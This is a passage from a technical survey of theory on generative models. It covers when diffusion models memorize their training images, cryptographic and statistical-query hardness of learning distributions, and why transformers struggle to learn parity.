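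$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma}=\frac{x-f^*(x)}{\sigma}.$$

When $\sigma$ is much smaller than the distances between training images, $f^*(x)$ is approximately $y_k$, the training image nearest to $x$. Under the equation, $x-y_k$ then shrinks in proportion to $\sigma$. In the example, a sample that is at 3 when $\sigma=0.1$ moves to 2.5 when $\sigma=0.05$ and to 2 when $\sigma=0$.

A more general argument also applies. The function $f^*$ gives the exact score of the noised empirical distribution, and running a diffusion backwards with the exact score recovers the distribution from before noise was added. The optimal model therefore outputs each training image with probability $1/n$.

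In Marcus's copying task, trillions of functions tied for the lowest training loss, but here only one function reaches it. Gaussian noise can move a training image to any point, so the loss determines the best network's output for every possible input. A larger network can approximate $f^*$ more closely, and if training always reached the optimum, more expressivity would produce more exact copies of the training images.

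In regression, a network can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict new cases well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. By contrast, *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof that a diffusion model cannot have both a small training loss and a small expected loss unless the number of training images grows exponentially with their dimension.

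This also changes how to read the sum of approximation, estimation and optimization errors. If the network with the lowest training loss has memorized the training set, a network whose training stops before reaching that minimum can have a lower expected loss, which makes the optimization "error" negative. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (Huang, Jiang and Wu, 2026) bounds the total error of a diffusion model by a sum with a separate term for the optimization gap. Such a bound can be valid even when the gap it counts as error is what prevents the model from copying its training data.

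### Two training times

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They converted the CelebA photographs to 32-by-32 grey-scale images and trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 of them. Their main network was a 4-million-parameter U-Net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions.

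At regular points in training, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated and real images through features from an image-recognition network. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

Quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorization began later for larger sets, at about 300 steps per training image. These two figures give the window in which training can stop with good, new images:

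| Training images | Good samples from | Memorization from | Safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 steps | 38,000 steps | none |
| 1,024 | 100,000 steps | 307,000 steps | 207,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 100,000 steps | 1,230,000 steps | 1,130,000 steps |

The window opens at about 330 images. Quadrupling the training set from 1,024 to 4,096 images makes the window more than five times as long. For 32,768 images, the rule predicts memorization at about 9.8 million steps. But the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps, so the rule may be less accurate for large sets, or this network may be close to the limit of what it can memorize.

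Each step used up to 512 images, so with 1,024 training images, the network had seen each one about 50,000 times before its samples were good and about 150,000 times before it began to copy them. When Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that every network had seen each of its images equally often, larger sets still delayed memorization in proportion to their size, which means repetition alone does not explain the delay.

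They also varied the width of the network, from 1 million to 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both the time the network took to produce good images and the time it took to begin copying. The number of images at which the window opens hardly changed.

### Why the smooth part comes first

The score that minimizes the training loss has a smooth part, close to the true score, and a sharply varying part that depends on exactly which images are in the training set. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before sharply varying ones, so training improves the approximation to the true score for a long time before it adds the sharply varying part, which makes samples reproduce individual training images.

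Bonnaire and colleagues worked this out for a two-layer random-feature network with Gaussian data. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer's. Since the output is linear in the trained weights, training splits into independent directions, and the error along each direction shrinks like $e^{-\lambda\tau}$ after training time $\tau$. The rate $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of a matrix that depends on the data and the random features. If one direction has rate 1 and another 0.001, at $\tau=5$ the first has 0.7% of its error left and the second has 99.5%.

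For networks with far more features than training images, and far more training images than dimensions, the eigenvalues that matter for the loss fall into two separate groups. The large eigenvalues do not depend on the number of images, and learning along their directions lowers both the training and test losses. Learning along the directions with small eigenvalues lowers the training loss but raises the test loss, and takes time proportional to the number of images. If there are more images than features, the network cannot memorize the images however long training lasts.

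Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same proportionality, and their analysis suggests a reason. The training loss is an average over $n$ images, so a correction that matters only near one image affects $1/n$ of the loss and receives $1/n$ of the gradient, while a correction that improves the score for images in general receives the full gradient. They make this precise for kernel methods, which describe very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. At low noise, the time needed to fit the corrections around individual images is at least proportional to $n/\sigma^{\nu}$, where $\nu$ depends on the smoothness of the kernel.

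They also trained a network with about half a billion parameters on 16,384 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. When they stopped training at the onset of memorization, the network produced good images and no copies of its training photographs. By the end of training, about 1% of its images were copies, while networks with the smallest training sets produced only copies. Memorization time was also proportional to the size of the training set for a diffusion model of text with 165 million parameters.

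The theory is less settled on whether the number of training steps or the number of processed images determines when copying starts. Favero and colleagues report that it starts after essentially the same number of steps with small batches as with the full training set. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, trained U-Nets on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 images and found that doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before copying started. They too found that the time before copying grows in proportion to the number of training images.

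### Capacity, learning rate and locality

Limited capacity, an older explanation for why diffusion models produce new images, cannot be the whole explanation, since the half-billion-parameter network was able to memorize but still produced new images for a long time. Capacity did make a difference in an experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, which Favero and colleagues describe. Small networks trained on separate sets of images learned the same score, while larger ones memorized. The small networks succeeded because they could not represent $f^*$, which reverses the usual argument from expressivity.

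The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, also matters. The diffusion loss usually rises steeply on either side of its minimum, so gradient descent with a large learning rate overshoots the minimum and cannot settle there. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that this can prevent memorization. In experiments, Marion and Wu found that higher learning rates improved the best samples, but the improvement appeared in the middle of training, whereas the proof concerns where training ends.

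Architecture may contribute too. Marion and Wu credit Kamb and Ganguli with the idea that convolutional networks create new images because they are local and apply the same filters everywhere in an image. Locality could have this effect because computing the weights $w_i(x)$ requires comparing the whole noisy image with each whole training image. A network whose output at a pixel depends only on the surrounding patch cannot make that comparison, and can at best find training patches that match.

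Different parts of a generated image may then come from different training photographs. If a network treated the left and right halves of an image separately, 1,000 training images would allow a million combinations. Most of these would be new, although in some the halves would not fit together.

According to Marion and Wu, Kadkhodaie and colleagues propose a different bias, in which convolutional networks naturally represent images through wave-like patterns adapted to the images' geometry. Neither bias rules out memorization in larger convolutional networks, since the convolutional U-Nets used by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues memorize when trained long enough. Architecture may still determine which new images the networks generate before then.

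In a toy model by Kaiser and Kollmann, the training points lie on a circle. An exact denoiser returns only those points, but a denoiser with some added error also produces points between them. Anything that keeps a network from fitting $f^*$ exactly can have a similar smoothing effect, so these explanations do not exclude one another.

### New images from the wrong distribution

Stopping before memorization ensures that samples are new, but not that they follow the target. Marion and Wu call these properties novelty and fidelity, and point out that pure noise has perfect novelty. The usual quality measures do not distinguish novelty from fidelity. In Marion and Wu's experiments, distances such as FID were nearly the same whether generated images were compared with training images or test images, even as the model went from producing new images to copying training images. The training and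 test images come from the same distribution, so any set of samples is about equally far from both.

Favero and colleagues tested fidelity directly with an artificial grammar, which lets a program check whether each generated string obeys the rules. The model needed roughly 4,000 training strings to learn all the rules. With 16,384 training strings, it produced new and mostly valid strings before it began to copy its training data. With 256, valid strings appeared only when the model started copying, so no stopping time gave strings that were both new and valid. In a deeper grammar, a model with too few examples learned the local rules but not the global ones.

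They also trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and had both generate images from the same noise. Until memorization began, the two models' images were nearly identical. This shows that the images did not depend on which training set was used, but it does not show that they were right. In the deeper grammar, two models trained on separate sets also agreed closely, although neither had learned all the rules.

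A theorem by Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues gives a more extreme case. They study very wide networks in the kernel approximation, with about as many training images as dimensions. The model class is universal and contains arbitrarily good approximations to both the true score and $f^*$. Training goes through three phases, here measured against the dimension $d$:

| Training time | What the network learns |
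|---|---|
| Proportional to $d$ | The covariance of the data; the expected loss reaches its minimum |
| A higher power of $d$ | Narrow corrections around training images; the training loss approaches zero, but the network forgets the covariance |
| Longer than any power of $d$ | The memorizing solution; the expected loss is twice as high as in the second phase |

The generated distribution is approximately Gaussian throughout the first phase and at least the beginning of the second, whatever the target. A network can therefore overfit the loss without copying any training examples, and a universal model class can still produce only an approximately Gaussian distribution.

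Real image generators do far better than this. The theorem does not cover networks that learn new features during training, architectures with built-in structure such as convolution, or data that are truly low-dimensional. Any explanation of why real generators do better has to use something of this kind. Yang notes that, for the worst target in $d$ dimensions, the Wasserstein error of any method shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. With hundreds of pixels, this rate is so slow that no training method succeeds without using the structure of the data.

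### Where copying still occurs

According to Marion and Wu, large diffusion models do not memorize because their training sets are so large that training ends long before memorization would begin. They consider the question "largely resolved". This explains the typical image well, but there are exceptions. Bonnaire and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues, among others, which found that Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and other image generators can output copies of their training images in more than a handful of cases.

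The argument about the $1/n$ share of the gradient suggests that duplication is one cause. An image that occurs 100 times in the training set has 100 times the usual share, so a network should learn its details about 100 times sooner. A data set can therefore be large enough to keep the network from memorizing most images but not those with many duplicates.

Captions may be another cause. Kaiser and Kollmann explain that the best denoiser for a given condition averages only over the training images that satisfy it. If a caption fits only one training image, the best denoiser for that caption returns that image at every noise level, however large the training set is. Their toy model predicts stronger memorization when conditions are more specific.

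Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller data set, which leaves less time before the model overfits. Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on part of a public image collection and again found that it started to overfit after a time proportional to the number of images. They recommend choosing when to stop training based on the size of the data set.

Even a model that never copies its training images can remove noise from them more accurately than from other images. Kaiser and Kollmann found such a gap between training and validation images in pretrained ImageNet models. The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels and grew with training time and model size. Monitoring the test loss may not be enough to prevent this, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues, whom they cite, found that generated samples can move closer to the training data while the test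 loss is still improving.

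## Distributions that a small network can produce but no efficient algorithm can learn

Suppose a small neural network generated the training data. A model class that contains this network has no approximation error, and the learner can have as many samples as it has time to process. Even so, for some very small networks, no algorithm appears able to learn a good model from those samples in a reasonable time.

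Reasonable time here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's dimension. The learner may output any efficient sampler, even one that looks nothing like the original network, so enlarging the model class doesn't help.

Michael Kearns and colleagues formalized this question in 1994 with a short example. *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models* (Risteski and Vuong, 2026) describes it. The example uses a pseudorandom function $f$, which is easy to compute with a secret key but which no efficient method can tell from a random function without the key. Each data point is $n$ coin flips $x$ followed by the $n$ bits of $f(x)$. A small autoregressive model can represent this distribution closely enough, because it can flip the first $n$ coins and compute the rest. (No efficient autoregressive model could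 represent the earlier strings, which put pseudorandom bits before their seed.) But an efficient learner who has only samples cannot work out $f(x)$ for a new $x$, however expressive its model class.

### A direction hidden in Gaussian noise

Hard cases also exist among distributions more ordinary than the output of a cipher. In *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, Chen, Li and Li (2022) study distributions produced by passing $d$-dimensional Gaussian noise through a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each output uses only about $\log d/\log\log d$ hidden units, up to a constant factor, and the weights grow at most polynomially with $d$. The ratio is about 3.5 for 784 dimensions and 5.3 for a million. They prove that no polynomial-time *statistical-query algorithm* can learn every such distribution, even to within a certain constant total variation distance.

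A statistical-query algorithm learns from averages over the target distribution, without access to individual samples. It submits a function $q$ with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of $q$ over the distribution, with an error of up to $\tau$. It can then submit another function. Averaging $q$ over $n$ samples gives an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so $\tau=0.01$ corresponds to roughly 10,000 samples.

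The proof hides an unusual distribution along one secret direction $v$. Perpendicular to $v$, the data are standard Gaussian. Along $v$, they follow a different distribution whose first $m$ moments (the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and so on up to $x^m$) match those of a Gaussian. For $m=5$, a simple example takes the value 0 with probability ⅔ and the values $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ with probability ⅙ each. Its odd moments are zero, like the Gaussian's, and its even moments are:

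| | Average of $x^2$ | Average of $x^4$ | Average of $x^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Three values | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A distribution with three possible values is at the maximum total variation distance from a Gaussian. Yet every polynomial of degree five or less in the $d$ coordinates has the same average as under a pure Gaussian. The averages first differ at degree six, and in 784 dimensions that means checking about $3\times10^{14}$ products of six coordinates.

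A theorem by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that if $m$ moments match, then under mild conditions statistical-query algorithms need at least $d^{cm}$ queries for some constant $c$. $m$ must therefore grow with $d$ to rule out every polynomial number of queries. The network needs a number of units proportional to $m$ and weights of roughly $m^m$. The weights stay below $d$ as long as $m$ is at most $\log d/\log\log d$, and this limit gives the network size in the theorem. The hard part was keeping the weights this small. Chen, Li and Li do this by starting from a function with infinitely steep jumps that matches the moments, then gradually flattening it with a differential equation that holds the low moments fixed.

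Gradient descent with large batches fits the statistical query model well, because the gradient of a loss is an average over the data and a large batch estimates it with a small error. Methods based on moments also fit the model, but algorithms that exploit exact relations between individual samples do not. Suppose the last bit of each string records whether an unknown subset of the other $n$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each string then gives a linear equation for the subset. A computer can quickly find the subset by solving slightly more than $n$ such equations, whereas statistical queries would take exponentially long. The bound of Chen, Li and Li needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that exploits such relations.

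### Accurate scores are enough, if something can learn them

One guarantee for diffusion models seems to conflict with these hardness results. *Sampling is as easy as learning the score* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a diffusion model with accurate scores samples accurately from almost any target. The proof assumes that the target has a finite second moment and a finite Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian, and that its true score is $L$-Lipschitz at every noise level. If the learned score has a root-mean-square error of about $\varepsilon$, then about $L^2d/\varepsilon^2$ denoising steps, ignoring logarithms, produce samples within a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$. The error is averaged over noised data, so the score may be badly wrong in regions that the data rarely reach. The target can have any number of separate clusters, which usually make sampling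 intractable. For targets with bounded support, such as images, stopping slightly before the noise reaches zero gives a similar guarantee in Wasserstein distance.

*High-accuracy sampling for diffusion models and log-concave distributions* (2026) writes guarantees of this type as a bound $\delta+C\,\varepsilon_{\text{score}}$. Taking more steps shrinks $\delta$ but not the error in the score. The title "Sampling is as easy as learning the score" is therefore compatible with sampling and learning the score both being very hard. Chen, Chewi and colleagues say that guarantees for learning the score would require an understanding of neural network training currently out of reach. They also use their theorem to show that if a good model of some family of distributions is hard to learn, the scores must be hard to learn too, since accurate scores would supply the model. This applies to the shallow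 ReLU push-forwards above.

Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, gave a direct proof for "Gaussian pancakes". These distributions are standard Gaussian in every direction except a secret direction $u$, along which the probability is concentrated in thin, evenly spaced layers.

A small calculation shows why the layers are hard to find. Suppose they are half a standard deviation apart, and the learner tests a guessed direction $w$ by averaging $\cos(4\pi\,w\cdot x)$ over the data. If $w=u$, the cosine is close to 1 on every layer, so the average is close to 1. If $w$ is 26 degrees off, the average is at most $3\times10^{-7}$ in size, and the learner would need trillions of samples to distinguish it from noise. In 100 dimensions, the probability that a random guess is within 26 degrees of the right axis is below $10^{-36}$. Since a fairly good guess scores no detectably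 better than a bad one, the test can't guide a search toward $u$.

That rules out only one test, while Song's theorem covers every efficient algorithm, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof turns sufficiently accurate scores into an efficient test that distinguishes pancakes from a plain Gaussian, and earlier work had shown that such a test would solve the lattice problems. Song also shows that ordinary residual networks can approximate the score efficiently, and that polynomially many samples are enough to identify $u$ by trying all directions. An algorithm can therefore find a good network eventually, but no polynomial-time algorithm can if the assumption holds.

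*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (Chewi, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to many other families. If we add noise to a point $x_0$ and use the true score to remove it, the total error over all noise levels, minus a correction that doesn't depend on the target, equals the negative log-density at $x_0$ up to a known constant. Accurate scores therefore give an estimate of the density that is correct to within a small factor at most points drawn from the target. So if the scores are reasonably smooth, learning them is hard whenever estimating the density in this sense is hard. In particular, under a standard lattice assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can accurately learn the scores of general Gaussian mixtures with $d^c$ components, however small the constant $c>0$.

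### When a fresh sample would be a forgery

These failures may not matter in practice. A model that output plain Gaussian noise for the pancake problem would be wrong, but Song points out that no polynomial-time test could detect the error without knowing $u$. Similarly, uniformly random strings would pass every efficient test in the example by Kearns and colleagues. Chewi and colleagues leave open whether learning a *sampler* for their Gaussian mixtures is also hard.

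Risteski and Vuong constructed distributions for which the failure is visible. They use Ising models, in which each of $N$ units is $+1$ or $-1$ and a configuration $x$ has probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\tfrac12\,x^{\top}Jx+h\cdot x\right),$$

where the matrix $J$ sets how strongly pairs of units interact and $h$ pushes individual units one way or the other. Into this formula they build the verification step of a digital signature scheme. With a signature scheme, anyone can check whether a signature fits a message, but only the holder of a secret key can sign. Typical configurations of the Ising model encode valid pairs of message and signature.

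A learner that produced a typical configuration with a new message would have forged a signature. If the scheme is secure, an efficient learner must therefore either reuse messages from its training data or produce configurations that the target almost never produces. Risteski and Vuong call these memorizing and hallucinating, and an efficient program with access to the training set can detect both. The result assumes that the Diffie–Hellman problem is hard, though the technique also works with other signature schemes.

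The learner fails here even when given $J$ and $h$, which determine the exact relative probability of any two configurations. Efficient algorithms can estimate $J$ and $h$ from samples of these models, but they cannot generate new samples, and the formula does not reveal the key that would make sampling easy.

In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) ask which abilities would be enough to make learning efficient. In their setting, an unknown rule divides bit strings into valid and invalid ones, as a compiler does with programs, and the learner sees random valid strings. With unlimited time, the number of examples needed scales with the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich the family of rules is. Assuming a suitable signature scheme exists, there is a family of rules that can't be learned efficiently even if the learner has efficient methods for three tasks: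 finding a rule that fits labelled examples, sampling the valid strings of any *known* rule, and learning to classify strings by statistical queries. These methods are enough if the learner can also sample strings that satisfy several rules at once.

### Stable networks that exist but that no algorithm finds

The results so far concern running time. Other theorems concern problems for which a suitable network exists but no algorithm can compute it, however long it runs.

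Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, study the reconstruction of an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, as in a fast MRI scan. The desired output is the solution of a standard minimization problem that favours sparse images. They prove that a network producing these solutions always exists. They also prove that for every whole number $K$ above 2 there is a class of well-conditioned problems with three properties:

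- No algorithm, even a randomized one, produces a network accurate to $K$ digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits, but it may need arbitrarily many training data.
- Some algorithm achieves $K-2$ digits with a fixed number of training data.

The difficulty comes from inputs that a computer can read to any precision but never exactly. A toy version of the problem is to find the numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ that satisfy $a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1$ and make $|x_1|+|x_2|$ as small as possible. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both close to 1. If $a_1$ is larger, the answer is close to $(1,0)$, and if $a_2$ is larger, it is close to $(0,1)$. An algorithm has to stop reading digits at some point. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree in every digit it has read, its output is at least about 0.7 away from one of the two possible answers. Replacing the 1 on the right-hand side with 0.01 would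 bring the answers 100 times closer together, allowing two more correct digits.

In Colbrook and colleagues' numerical test, networks trained on 8,000 examples behaved as predicted, with errors of at least 0.26 for a class with $K=1$ and a few millionths for one with $K=6$. Nobody would notice an error as small as the second in a scan, so the theorem's practical importance depends on where the barrier lies for a real class of problems. Colbrook and colleagues also prove that, under conditions typical of MRI, an algorithm can compute stable networks whose error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related theorem, that no algorithm can reliably approximate the loss-minimizing weights of certain small networks, but this leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the function those networks compute.

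Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, study classifiers that small input changes can fool. In their construction, the true label depends only on the first coordinate and alternates between 0 and 1 many times along it. The second coordinate is 0 for one label and a tiny number $\delta$ for the other. A small network can divide the second coordinate by $\delta$ and get every example right, but then a change of size $\delta$ to that coordinate flips its answer. A stable classifier has to follow the alternations in the first coordinate instead, and a fixed network can follow only a limited number of them. For example, the output of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 101 straight pieces along a line, so it can switch labels at most 101 times.

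For large enough data sets, every network of a given architecture is therefore inaccurate or unstable. The universality theorem supplies a network that is both accurate and stable only by letting the size grow with the data. Bastounis and colleagues present this as a paradox in which such networks exist but deep learning doesn't find them, which is a little misleading because none exist within the fixed architecture. Their second theorem does show a gap between existence and computation. For some training sets, no randomized algorithm can compute, with probability better than one half, the outputs of a network that provably comes close to the lowest training loss. The algorithm again reads its inputs to finite precision, and finitely many digits can't distinguish a tiny $\delta$ from zero.

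### Are these only worst cases?

One objection is that researchers designed all these distributions to be hard to learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes this point about similar theorems for classifiers, noting that they do not prove that practical networks can't be learned and do not replace the study of natural data.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) notes that cryptographic lower bounds are average-case results, which show that a randomly chosen member of the hard family is hard to learn. "Worst case" is therefore not quite the right description. In the pancake family, almost every direction is as hard to learn as any other, though the family itself is still artificial.

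One general property of real data that might exclude such families is that an efficient process presumably generates it. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo wrote that "real life is not so adversarial" as to solve intractable problems just to trouble us. In *Samplability makes learning easier*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) show that this assumption can make classification much easier. They construct a task that requires exponentially many examples in general, but that a learner can master in polynomial time if an efficient process generates the inputs. The assumption does not exclude the distributions in this section, because small networks and short programs generate them.

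The constructions are delicate, which is a better reason for optimism. The hidden direction is hard to detect only because every low-order statistic matches a Gaussian's almost perfectly. In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels have similar values, and even crude averages show this, so a learner gets useful feedback from the start. Natural data do contain some hard parts, such as the signed messages and encrypted files on web pages, but a language model can learn what a signature looks like and predict the surrounding text well without learning to forge one. So a hardness theorem bears on a real task only if someone shows that the task resembles the hard family in the part that matters. A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned also needs this step.

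### What the positive results assume

Theorems that do guarantee learning have to assume something that keeps the hard cases out. For three families, the border between easy and hard is surprisingly close to home:

| Family | Efficient algorithms exist for | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks fed Gaussian noise | no hidden layer | one hidden layer, about $\log d/\log\log d$ units per output (statistical queries) |
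| Gaussian mixtures | spherical components with bounded centres | $d^c$ components of any shape (learning the score) |
| Ising models | eigenvalues of $J$ spread over less than 1 | eigenvalues spread over slightly more than 1 (sampling) |

In the row on mixtures, each pancake is a Gaussian that is very thin in one direction, so the shape of the components matters more than their number. Physicists find similar boundaries between easy and hard cases in models of disordered magnets. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that abrupt phase transitions along the denoising path can block diffusion, flow-based and autoregressive samplers, although in other regions these samplers succeed where older Monte Carlo methods fail.

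Other guarantees bound the number of samples needed but not the computing time. They classically assume that the density is smooth, which is too weak an assumption for images. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) cites a bound of about $\varepsilon^{-(d+2\beta)/\beta}$ samples for an error of $\varepsilon$ in total variation, where $d$ is the dimension of the data and $\beta$ measures the smoothness. With 784 pixels and $\beta=2$, halving the error takes $2^{394}$ times as many samples, and no method can do substantially better for smooth densities in general.

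Low dimension helps much more. Wu and Cai assume that the data lie on several flat subspaces of dimension at most $k$, with light tails on each. When $k$ is at least 2, diffusion needs about $\varepsilon^{-k}$ samples for a Wasserstein error of $\varepsilon$. For $k=10$, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many samples, regardless of the number of pixels. Many earlier results required a single subspace or curved surface and a density that never comes close to zero on it, which excludes data with separate clusters. Wu and Cai need neither condition. Their theorem gives no useful bound for Gaussian pancakes, because each layer has $d-1$ dimensions. For discrete data such as text, *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) similarly assumes that nearly all the probability falls on a small fraction of the possible strings.

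A single measure of complexity seems unlikely to replace these separate assumptions. The VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs in classification, but Tewari reports a proof that no scale-invariant measure defined from the class alone can do the same for learning distributions.

Even the favourable theorems often concern a different learner from the one people use. Wu and Cai estimate the score with an explicit formula, a weighted average over training points that takes the subspaces into account, and they call it a proof device rather than a practical alternative to a neural network. Their proof shows that the data contain enough information to learn the target, but it does not address whether gradient descent on a neural network extracts that information.

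## Which representable solutions gradient descent reaches

A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of 1s, and even parity otherwise. Researchers have written out by hand transformer weights that compute parity for strings of any length, but transformers trained on examples of parity usually do no better than guessing.

### A transformer for parity, written by hand

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, gave the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity. Attention takes weighted averages, so for a string of length $n$ with $k$ ones, the first layer can compute $k/n$. Each position also has a code for its own place $i$, and three ReLU units there compute

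$$\frac1n\Big(\max(0,k-i-1)-2\max(0,k-i)+\max(0,k-i+1)\Big).$$

This is $1/n$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else, so it marks the position whose number equals the count of 1s. The second layer determines whether the marked position is odd by comparing an average that favours odd positions with one that favours even positions.

The network classified strings of up to 1,000 bits perfectly, but with very little confidence, because averaging dilutes a mark at a single position. At a length of 100, it gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.50004. Layer normalization, a standard part of transformers that rescales the activations at each position to a fixed variance, can bring this probability as close to 1 as we like. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer construction that also begins by averaging the bits.

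Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and the same position codes. None learned parity with any settings they tried. To see why, they started from their own solution and varied only the weight that computes $k/n$, whose correct value is 1. The loss oscillated rapidly. If the weight is 1.002, a string with 500 ones gets its mark at position 501, which flips the answer, and at 1.004 the mark moves to 502, which flips it back. The slope of the loss therefore gives almost no information about where the solution is.

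Other architectures learn parity with less difficulty. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network to compute it at a fixed length. Recurrent networks, which read one bit at a time, learn it easily and generalize to longer strings.

### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to how strongly parity depends on each bit. The sensitivity of a yes-or-no function at a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length $n$:

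$$as_n(f)=\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\#\{i: f(x^{\oplus i})\neq f(x)\},$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped.

For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. Majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1, depends on single bits only when the string is almost balanced. With three bits, 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 and the other six strings have sensitivity 2, so the average is 1.5. For large $n$ the average is about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. The differences are large at 101 bits:

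| Function | Average sensitivity | Strings where no single flip matters |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | none |
| Majority | about 8 | 84% |
| First bit of the string | 1 | none |

Transformers learn majority and the first bit well at moderate lengths.

Attention averages over positions, so without layer normalization, flipping one of $n$ bits changes a transformer's output by an amount proportional to $1/n$. A transformer that computes parity confidently must magnify this small difference. Layer normalization can do so because it divides by the standard deviation of the activations, which is tiny when they are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin prove that for parity, with bounded weights, the mean squared magnification must grow with the length of the string, roughly like $\sqrt n$. Majority requires no such growth on average.

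But the activations are nearly equal only if the weights balance very precisely. A small random change to the weights usually spoils the balance. The standard deviation then rises, the magnification falls, and single bits lose their influence on the output. For a transformer $T_\theta$ with outputs of $-1$ and $1$, Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb{E}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(T_\theta)}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

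where $\Delta$ is a random change of length $\rho$, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width. The last term is negligible for wide networks. For parity the right-hand side is then close to 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0, halfway between yes and no. For majority it is close to 0. So any transformer that computes parity on long strings sits in a sharp, isolated minimum of the loss, and even a tiny error in its weights ruins its answers once the strings are long enough.

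The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path of training, and it applies only in the limit of long strings. Training sometimes succeeds at short, fixed lengths. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on lengths from 4 to 30 and kept only the runs that fitted their function, so their results don't show how often training fails. Among these runs, the minima for parity became steadily sharper as the strings grew longer, while the minima for the other functions were orders of magnitude flatter. At a length of 25 bits, the loss suddenly fell to zero just as the sharpness jumped.

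### How much of parameter space computes parity

Another way to ask whether training can find a function is to measure how many settings of the weights compute it. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, draw all the weights of a transformer at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for all sufficiently long inputs of $N$ bits, the resulting function has at least

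$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings on which no single flip changes the answer, where $D$ is the width and $L$ the number of layers. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at every length have a total volume of zero.

This result assumes that layer normalization can divide by arbitrarily small numbers. Practical implementations prevent this by adding a small constant to the divisor, which limits transformers further. Kövér and colleagues prove that if answers must exceed a fixed margin of confidence, any fixed transformer with this constant fails on every non-constant function once the inputs are long enough.

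The theorems can't explain on their own what training finds, because they also rule out reading the first bit. Kövér and colleagues trained transformers that do this reliably, and explain that the theorems may take effect only at lengths beyond those used in practice. For a transformer with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the size of LLaMA 7B, the exponent is about 59. Up to about 535 bits, $N^{59}$ exceeds the total number of strings, so the guarantee can't take effect before that length, and it may take effect only much later.

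Gradient descent can also approach solutions that have zero volume in weight space. For example, only one slope gives the best line through some data, but a slope close to it is good enough. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that for parity on long strings, weights close to a solution are usually not good enough.

### A language that repeats one symbol

Training can also fail on a task that depends on very little of the input. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained transformers on SpamLang, an artificial language in which each sequence repeats one randomly chosen symbol. After the first symbol, the model only has to copy the previous one.

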